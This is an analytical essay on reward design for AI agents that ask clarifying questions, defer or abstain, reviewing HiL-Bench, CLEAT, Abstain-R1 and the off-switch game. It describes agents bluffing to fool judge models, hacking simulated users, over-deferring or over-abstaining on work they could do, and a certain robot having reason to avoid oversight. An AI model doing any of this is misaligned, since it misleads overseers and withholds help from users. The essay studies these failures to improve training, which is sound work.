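A trainer who wants more clarifying questions might raise $d$ to 0.5. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a clear but hard task then earns 0.4 on average by trying and 0.5 by deferring. It will pass all such tasks to people, although it could do most of them itself. That might be sensible where mistakes do serious harm, but here it is a side effect of a reward meant for unclear tasks.

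The same reward also weakens the incentive to improve. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that raises its chance of success from 30% to 70% still does best by deferring, so its score stays at 0.5. If it stops trying such tasks, it gets no feedback on whether it would have succeeded.

Lowering $d$ causes the opposite problem. With $w = 1$ and $d = 0$, an agent that knows 60% of users mean age today earns 0.2 points on average by assuming that meaning and 0 by asking. It will guess every time and be wrong for the other 40% of users, even though a short question would have shown what they meant. If the trainer also deducts 0.2 points per deferral to discourage interruptions, the confidence threshold for guessing falls to 40%, and the agent guesses even when the readings are equally likely.

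Here $p is the chance that the grader accepts the agent's work. A grader that rejects correct work, as some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench did, lowers $p$ and can lead an agent to defer on tasks that are clear and within its ability.

### What happens as skill grows

A more skilled agent should need fewer handovers, but it still can't know which age a user had in mind unless the user or the context supplies that information. Compared with trying alone, the two kinds of help are worth

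$$\text{question: } (1+w)\,s\,(1-r) - c, \qquad \text{handover of a clear task: } (1+w)(e - s) - h,$$

where $e$ is the expert's chance of success. The value of a question rises with the agent's skill $s$, because an agent that can do the work makes better use of the answer. The value of a handover falls.

A fixed reward can therefore make an agent stop asking just as its questions become more useful. Suppose 80% of users mean the same reading, and the agent defers when its chance of success is below 75%. An agent that does the work correctly 60% of the time has a 48% chance of success overall, so it defers. If training raises its skill to 95%, its overall chance rises to 76% and it stops deferring, even though it will answer the wrong question for one user in five. With $w = 1$, the same training raises the value of asking from 0.24 to 0.38 points, before any deduction for the user's time.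 It lowers the value of handing a clear task to a perfect expert from 0.8 to 0.1 points.

Reducing $d$ during training, so that the agent hands over less as it improves, would make this worse. At $d = 0$, the 95% agent would guess whenever it thought more than about 53% of users meant the same thing.

Improving the agent can also raise $r$, because a stronger agent finds more of the missing details itself. It should then ask only the questions that the user alone can answer.

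Even when a task is unclear, the value of a question depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave agents tool-use tasks with an unclear goal and clarified it at different points in the run. Agents that got the goal 10% of the way through solved 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Those that got it at 70% solved 39%, about the same as if they had never been told. Details about inputs, such as which data to use, stayed useful until about halfway. Supplying them at 90% lowered success to 25%, compared with 33% for never supplying them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of detail, but giving the same reward for a question at any point would clearly reward late ones too much.

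### When a judge decides the cause

An obvious remedy is to pay more for questions about real gaps than for other deferrals. Someone, or more often a language model, then has to judge which questions qualify. Suppose a question judged to expose a real gap earns $b$ points and any other question costs $m$. An agent that lacks skill could write a question that makes the request look unclear. If this fools the judge with probability $q$, the question earns $qb - (1-q)m$ on average, which is positive when

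$$q > \frac{m}{b+m}.$$

With $b = m = 1$, an agent that asks a question to hide its lack of skill gains points on average if it fools the judge more than half the time. Raising the penalty to 3 raises that threshold to 75%. But a judge also rejects some good questions, and with the higher penalty, an agent whose good questions pass only 70% of the time would lose points on average by asking them.

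The condition compares bluffing with an option worth zero. If the agent's best alternative is worth $v$, the limit becomes $(m+v)/(b+m)$. Suppose $b = m = 1$, and the agent has a 25% chance of success, gaining a point if it succeeds and losing one if it fails. Trying then earns it −0.5 on average, so if trying is its only alternative, bluffing is better whenever it works more than 25% of the time. If the agent could instead earn 0.3 points by admitting that it can't do the task, the limit would rise to 65%. Rewarding this admission therefore makes bluffing less attractive, but too large a reward recreates the problem of the agent passing on work it could have done.

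A judge's published accuracy may not be enough to determine $q$. For example, HiL-Bench's simulated user accepted 91% of relevant questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. If half of all the questions were relevant, it accepted about 3% of the irrelevant ones. If 95% were relevant, it accepted more than half of the irrelevant ones. Training can also raise $q$, because the agent learns to write whatever kind of question the judge accepts.

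A judge can also assess a question correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, the dermatitis agent can't link its tables, but it earns $b$ points by asking about "over 18". A trainer can catch this by also scoring the final result, since the agent will still fail after its question is answered.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most current benchmarks use an extreme version of the single reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. In the model above, this means $w = d = 0$, so the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

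*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Grading by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini first.

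Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ in advance, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error and giving no points for declining. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. By the formula above, giving 0.75 points for declining and nothing for an error produces the same threshold. The *Nature* paper tested this second version on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They declined more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by declining every question. A well-chosen reward therefore isn't sufficient if the agent overestimates its chance of success.

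Kalai and colleagues cover missing knowledge and deliberately leave out unclear requests. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the question and the answer, so this doesn't count as one. They mention asking questions as another way to express uncertainty, but their three outcomes are right, wrong and "I don't know". A clarifying question would have to count as "I don't know", even though it could then lead to a correct answer.

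A model that doesn't know the full answer can also safely give a less precise one instead of declining. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) train models to do this when they are unsure of the details, for example by giving a year of birth instead of a full date. A model learns to say "I don't know" only when its sampled answers don't agree even at a coarse level. The paper's questions are clear about which fact is needed, so disagreement is a reasonable sign of ignorance. With ambiguous questions, the same method could teach a model to claim ignorance of facts it knows.

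### Learning to defer

The threshold above ignores who receives the task. Research on learning to defer takes this into account by training a model together with a rule for passing cases to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if only accuracy matters, the best rule is to hand over a case $x$ when

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x).$$

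The left side is the probability of the most likely answer, and the right side is the probability that the expert's answer $M$ matches the correct answer $Y$. A model with a 60% chance of being right should defer to an expert with an 80% chance, but not to one with a 50% chance. If the penalty for deferring is the same for every expert, the problem reduces to the older rule with a single threshold.

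The expert may do better for either of two reasons. In an example Mozannar and Sontag construct, the expert can work out a complicated boundary between two classes that the model is too simple to represent. In other cases, the expert has information the model doesn't receive. The first advantage is skill and the second is closer to a missing detail, but the rule treats them alike because it uses only the expert's accuracy.

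This works because the expert always makes the final decision and returns nothing to the model. The rule therefore can't represent a user who supplies one fact and lets the agent finish. It does show why handing over an unclear request can be useless. If a database specialist is as unsure as the agent about what "over 18" means, each has a 50% chance of being right.

In the constructed example, the best simple model also ignores the cases the expert handles well and specialises in the rest. That division of labour is good if the model's abilities are fixed, but an agent still in training might never learn to do the work that people already do well.

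### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that is uncertain about what a person wants. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if $U$ isn't negative. Waiting is therefore better than the robot's best alternative by

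$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0),$$

which is never negative. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 and −1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, but waiting is worth 0.5 because the human blocks the bad half. If the action is 90% likely to be good, the advantage of waiting falls to 0.1, and if the robot is certain, it falls to zero. A robot that is certain and also thinks the human might choose badly has a reason to avoid oversight. The authors conclude that the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty about a person's preferences, combined with confidence that the person will choose well. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch working.

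The game models an unclear task but not a lack of skill, since the robot always carries out the action as promised. $U$ could also reflect the chance that the robot will botch the job without changing the mathematics, but the result relies on the human knowing $U$. Users normally know which age they meant, but few can tell in advance whether an agent will link two tables correctly. Asking for approval is therefore a weaker safeguard against a lack of skill than against an unclear task.

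A user's yes-or-no decision on a proposal is also less useful than an answer to a question. If the able dermatitis agent proposes to count patients who are over 18 today, half of users will stop it and get nothing, so the proposal is worth 0.5 on average. Asking which age they mean is worth 1, not counting the user's time.

Making the agent more uncertain gives it more incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the agent becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. A generous reward for deferring can also make the agent less useful.

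### When the cause doesn't matter

One reward is enough in some settings. Suppose an epidemiologist who writes her own database queries is watching the agent work. Whenever it stops, she fixes the problem in about two minutes, either by specifying the age or by rewriting the query. Asking and handing over then take the same amount of her time and lead to the same help. If $d$ equals the average value of her help minus the value of the time she spends, the single threshold gives the right decision in both cases.

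Research on classifiers that can decline to answer reaches a similar conclusion. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that a system with several detectors can simply decline a case if any of them objects, provided nobody needs to know the reason. Finding the reason takes more care when detectors overlap, for instance by choosing the order in which they run. (Their own category of "ambiguity" would be no help here, because it includes cases where the model is too simple for the problem.)

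For an agent, this simple case holds only if the person can resolve either problem, both take about as much effort to resolve, and nobody uses the deferrals to decide what to fix. The first condition fails if the user is a hospital manager who can explain a request but can't write queries. The second fails if clarifying takes ten seconds and doing the work takes an hour. The third usually fails during development, since better instructions would prevent some deferrals and better training would prevent others.

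When deferrals differ in cost, their rewards can differ too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. To know which cost applies, the trainer would need to identify the cause of the deferral, or at least the kind of help the agent used.

Alternatively, the trainer can let the task continue after a question, score the final result, and deduct points for the person's time. The values in the first table then become the agent's actual scores, and nobody has to label the cause. An unskilled agent gains nothing by asking which age the user meant, because it still fails afterwards. It could gain by asking the user how to link the tables, so the deduction has to reflect how much of the work the user does. To estimate whether a question or a handover would help it more, the agent still has to judge for itself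 whether the problem lies in the request or in its own ability.

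## Experiments in training agents to ask

Besides testing models on HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1 gives one score for a whole task, which makes it hard to learn from, so they rewarded individual questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a registered blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or asked about a blocker it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also got a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found.

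Without the bonus, a question with probability $q$ of hitting a blocker earns $0.3q - 0.1(1-q)$ points on average, which is positive when $q$ is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, each new blocker found also adds 0.25 to the bonus, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. An agent can therefore waste many questions and still score above zero. One that found all four blockers would score 2.2 points with no wasted questions and 0.1 points with 21.

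No part of this reward depends on whether the model completes the task, so a model that can't write the query earns as much for a good question as one that can. Qwen3 32B probably often earned reward in training for questions about tasks it couldn't complete, because the researchers chose the tasks to suit much stronger models.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. *HiL-Bench*, their summary on Scale's website, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model didn't just ask more. It also solved more tasks, although it wasn't rewarded for solving them. The size of the gains is uncertain because 30 tasks contain only about 110 to 120 blockers, and a single task changes the pass rate by 3.3 points.

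Training on database tasks alone also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. But both domains use the same simulated user, and every task has something missing, so a model could improve in both by learning which questions that user accepts and that something is always missing.

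It is hard to predict what such a model would do on a task that is clear but too difficult for it. In training, failed queries and confusing tables occurred only in tasks with missing information, so the model may have learned to treat any trouble as a sign that something is missing. It would then question a user who has nothing to add. But it also lost points whenever it asked for help with the programming, because the simulated user rejects such questions. It might therefore not mention a difficulty, or word it as a question about requirements. Running the trained model on the complete versions of the tasks would show how it behaves.

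### Rewarding useful, answerable questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing details affect success in software work. They removed up to three kinds of information from reports in SWE-bench Verified. An agent succeeded on 23.7% of the 700 incomplete versions it attempted, compared with 43.8% of the complete ones. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed, averaging how much it changed the predicted result across different combinations of the others.

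Error information, such as an error message, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.098) and the expected behaviour of the software (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide. The order may also depend on the agent's skill, since an agent that can reproduce a bug will see the error message without asking for it.

The researchers also examined which questions users can answer. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. "Share the stack trace" is a typical example, while "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the software's internals, which someone reporting a bug may not know. An agent could often find such details in the code, so penalising these questions discourages it from passing its own work to the user.

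Both findings went into the reward for CLARITI, a module with 8 billion parameters that asks questions before a separate agent starts on the code:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}})$$

The first two parts penalise questions that the report already answers and generic questions that would fit almost any report. The third is the share of questions that can be answered, and the fourth weights each question by the measured importance of the information it requests. A language model scores the parts in this order, and a set of questions that fails any stage gets no reward.

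The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user:

| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, so its main gain is that it needed 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. But only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable.

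When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions at all. They attribute this to the confusion that unanswerable questions add. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain such a large drop.

CLARITI doesn't write the code, so its questions can't come from trouble with the programming. It can still miss gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice. It also has no way to warn the user that the coding agent lacks the skill for the task. Because every report in training and testing was incomplete, the results don't show whether it would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing.

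### Comparing a question with carrying on

*CLEAT* values a question by how much it improves the result. From the same point in a task, and with the same hidden user goal, the agent continues several times after asking a chosen question and several times without asking it. The value of question $z$ at point $h$ is

$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the agent's average result after asking and $V^\pi$ is its average result if it carries on. The $\pi$ indicates that both depend on the agent as it is now. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value, and at the end of training it asks a question only if the predicted value is above zero.

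This method distinguishes an unclear task from an unskilled agent without needing labels, because a question about a missing detail has high value for an agent that can use the answer and none for an agent that would fail even with it.

A question's value also changes as the agent learns, as the previous section's formulas predict. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six test settings. They also tried choosing which questions to explore by how much the answers reveal about the user. This was worse in all six settings, and in two it was worse than no guidance. An answer can reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. For example, if the only two flights are with the same airline, learning which airline the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose between them.

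Unlike HiL-Bench, the IN3 benchmark includes complete instructions as well as vague ones. The agent should ask if an instruction is vague and proceed if it isn't. CLEAT's version of Qwen3 4B chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for the best alternative, which learned from example conversations. CLEAT's version asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, but it would choose correctly only half the time if half the instructions were clear.

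The trained agent still asks needless questions. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, so its accuracy on clear ones must be below 84%. This means it asked for clarification on more than 16% of the clear instructions. If four in five instructions were vague, that share would be about 23%.

The benchmark doesn't show whether those needless questions came on the harder tasks. The method gives the agent no way to hand over work it can't do. The controller chooses from a list of at most six missing details, so an agent that lacks skill can only carry on and fail. Asking carries no penalty unless a benchmark sets one, so even a tiny expected gain justifies interrupting the user. The method also needs many attempts from the same starting point, which is practical with simulated users but not with real ones.

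### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A few experiments reward a model differently when it lacks information than when it lacks skill. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions with missing information, such as one that asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. When information is missing, the model gets 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable question, it gets 1 point for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

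Suppose the model thinks a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and that it can always explain what would be missing. If it has probability $p$ of solving the question when it is answerable, abstaining pays better when

$$u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}.$$

A model that is sure it could solve the question should abstain only if $u$ is above 67%, while a model with no chance of solving it should abstain if $u$ is above 50%. Lack of skill therefore still makes the model a little quicker to blame the question. But if the model knows that a question is clear, it should always guess, because admitting that the question is too hard loses it a point.

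The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions made a large difference:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | "I don't know" on unanswerable questions | Correctly explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained with the penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

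About 70% of the training questions were answerable. If the mix were the same in deployment, about 59% of the fully trained model's abstentions would be on unanswerable questions, compared with 49% for the model trained without the penalty.

Rewarding a model for explaining what a question was missing wasn't enough to teach it to do so. Liang and colleagues showed their model thousands of worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing on only 8.5%.

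Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, also found that models learn to abstain before they learn to ask. When a maths or logic problem lacks a necessary fact, their reward function gives 1 point for asking, 0.6 for a conditional answer that treats the missing value as a variable, and 0.3 for abstaining. It deducts 0.3 for stating an assumption and 1 for guessing silently. Abstention rose quickly in training, while asking and conditional answers rose more slowly.

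An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this reward scored 51.7 on problems with missing facts, compared with 48.7 for a model rewarded only for saying "I don't know". The test grades responses using the same categories as the reward, so this small gain partly reflects how closely the model learned the grading scheme. The model trained with this reward also solved 91.5% of a set of ordinary maths problems, compared with 88.0% for the "I don't know" model and 93.9% for a model trained only on complete problems.

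Rewarding only the final response may not teach a model to give the right reason for refusing. *HumblePRM* (2026) tests this with questions about unclear images and counts a refusal as a success only if the model says the visual evidence is insufficient. Rewarding the final response left the success rate almost unchanged (48.7% before training, 48.3% after), while rewarding each step of the reasoning raised it to 61.6%. The final response alone doesn't show whether a model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and answered anyway.

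### Rewarding an admission that a task is too hard

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards search agents for declining questions they would probably get wrong. The reward for abstaining is roughly $1-p$, where $p$ is the agent's estimated chance of success, minus a penalty that the method adjusts to keep the agent from abstaining too often. Trying earns $p$ on average, so before the penalty, abstaining is better when the chance of success is below 50%. As with any reward based only on the chance of success, the reward for abstaining is the same whether a question is ambiguous or just too hard, even though the agent could have asked the user to clarify the ambiguous one.

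The training method can add its own bias. Several of these experiments have the model attempt each question many times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) notes that if every attempt at a question either fails or abstains, scoring abstention above failure will reinforce abstention. The model may then stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. KARL reduces this risk by first training the model only on whether its answers are right, and adjusting abstention afterwards. When the model was trained only on whether its answers were right, it stopped abstaining completely.

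### Getting answers out of a simulated user

Most of these experiments use a language model to play the user, and agents can learn to exploit it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much the reply increases the probability that the agent assigns to the user's true goal. A simulated user that is too helpful reveals the goal even when the question is generic, so the agent can earn a high reward without working out what is missing. They therefore used a stricter simulated user that gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

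They also tried a reward based on a language model's judgment of the questions' quality. They trained on tasks from a simulated shop, where each reward raised the success rate from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, which the model hadn't trained on, their own reward raised it from 14.3% to 17.3%, but the judge's reward lowered it to 8.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so these differences are uncertain, but questions that look good to a judge evidently don't always help.

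*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". An agent can learn phrases that get extra hints from a predictable simulated user, so its training reward rises while its ability to do the tasks falls. Varying the simulated user's replies more reduced the problem. *InfoPO* (2026) proposes checking whether high rewards come from targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, or from open ones like "Could you tell me more?"

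A simulated user that gives bad answers causes the opposite problem, because good questions go unrewarded. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), an agent trained with GPT-4o as the user asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries, compared with only 46% when the user was a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

HiL-Bench's simulated user rejects broad questions, so the trained model couldn't have succeeded just by asking for more detail. But if it accepted more than a quarter of the irrelevant questions of some kind, training would reinforce asking that kind of question.

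### Rewarding questions at the right time

HiL-Bench gives the same reward whether an agent asks a question at the start of a task or near the end. The results in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* suggest that timing should affect the reward, but that no single penalty for lateness would suit every task. In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal was useful only early on. In software tasks, agents solved 86% when they learned the goal 10% of the way through, 71% when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 46% when they never learned it. Agents also can't always ask early, because some gaps become visible only during the work.

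Current models often ask late. In 300 runs on simulated office tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked a question 52% of the time, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its runs, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A reward that ignores timing gives them no incentive to ask sooner.

In some tasks, getting the missing detail made no difference at any point. Agents solved 12% of the tool-use tasks with a missing constraint, whether they had the constraint from the start or never got it. They solved none of the office tasks with a missing constraint in either case. Because the gaps were real, agents would have earned the full reward for finding them, even though they usually failed the tasks when they had the answer.

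Rewards based on the final result handle both problems better. In *CLEAT*, a question that comes too late to help has no value, and neither does one whose answer the agent can't use. The agent that carries on can still ask later, so the comparison also measures whether asking now is better than waiting.

### Comparing the rewards

| Training method | What earns a reward | Who or what decides that a gap is real | Clear tasks included? | Separate response for lack of skill? |
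|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench (Elfeki and colleagues) | Questions that hit a blocker, and the share of blockers found | Annotators register the gaps, and a model matches questions to them | No | No |
| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Specific, answerable questions about important details | A model with access to the complete report | No | No |
| *CLEAT* | Better results after asking than after carrying on | The results of repeated attempts | Yes, in the IN3 test | No |
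| Information gain (Deng and colleagues) | Replies that make the user's true goal more probable | The hidden goal and a simulated user | Not tested separately | No |
| Abstain-R1 (Liang and colleagues) | Right answers, and explanations of what is missing | Labels and a reference explanation | Yes, about 70% of training | No, and abstaining on a clear question costs a point |
| Tong and colleagues | Right answers, and asking, conditional answers or abstention when a fact is missing | Generated gaps, which a model checks | Yes, about 70% of training | No |
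| *To Answer or to Abstain* | Right answers, and abstention when success is unlikely | Nothing, because the reward depends only on the chance of success | Not separated from unclear ones | Abstention, but also for unclear questions |

None of these methods rewards an agent for both asking about a missing detail and warning that it may not be able to do the work. Researchers could train agents to do both by giving them the complete and incomplete versions of each HiL-Bench task and measuring how often they solve the complete one. A clarifying question would earn points only if the answer improved the result, and handing the task over would earn points only if the agent usually failed with full information. If a task was incomplete and the agent would usually fail even the complete version, it would need to mention both problems to get full marks.
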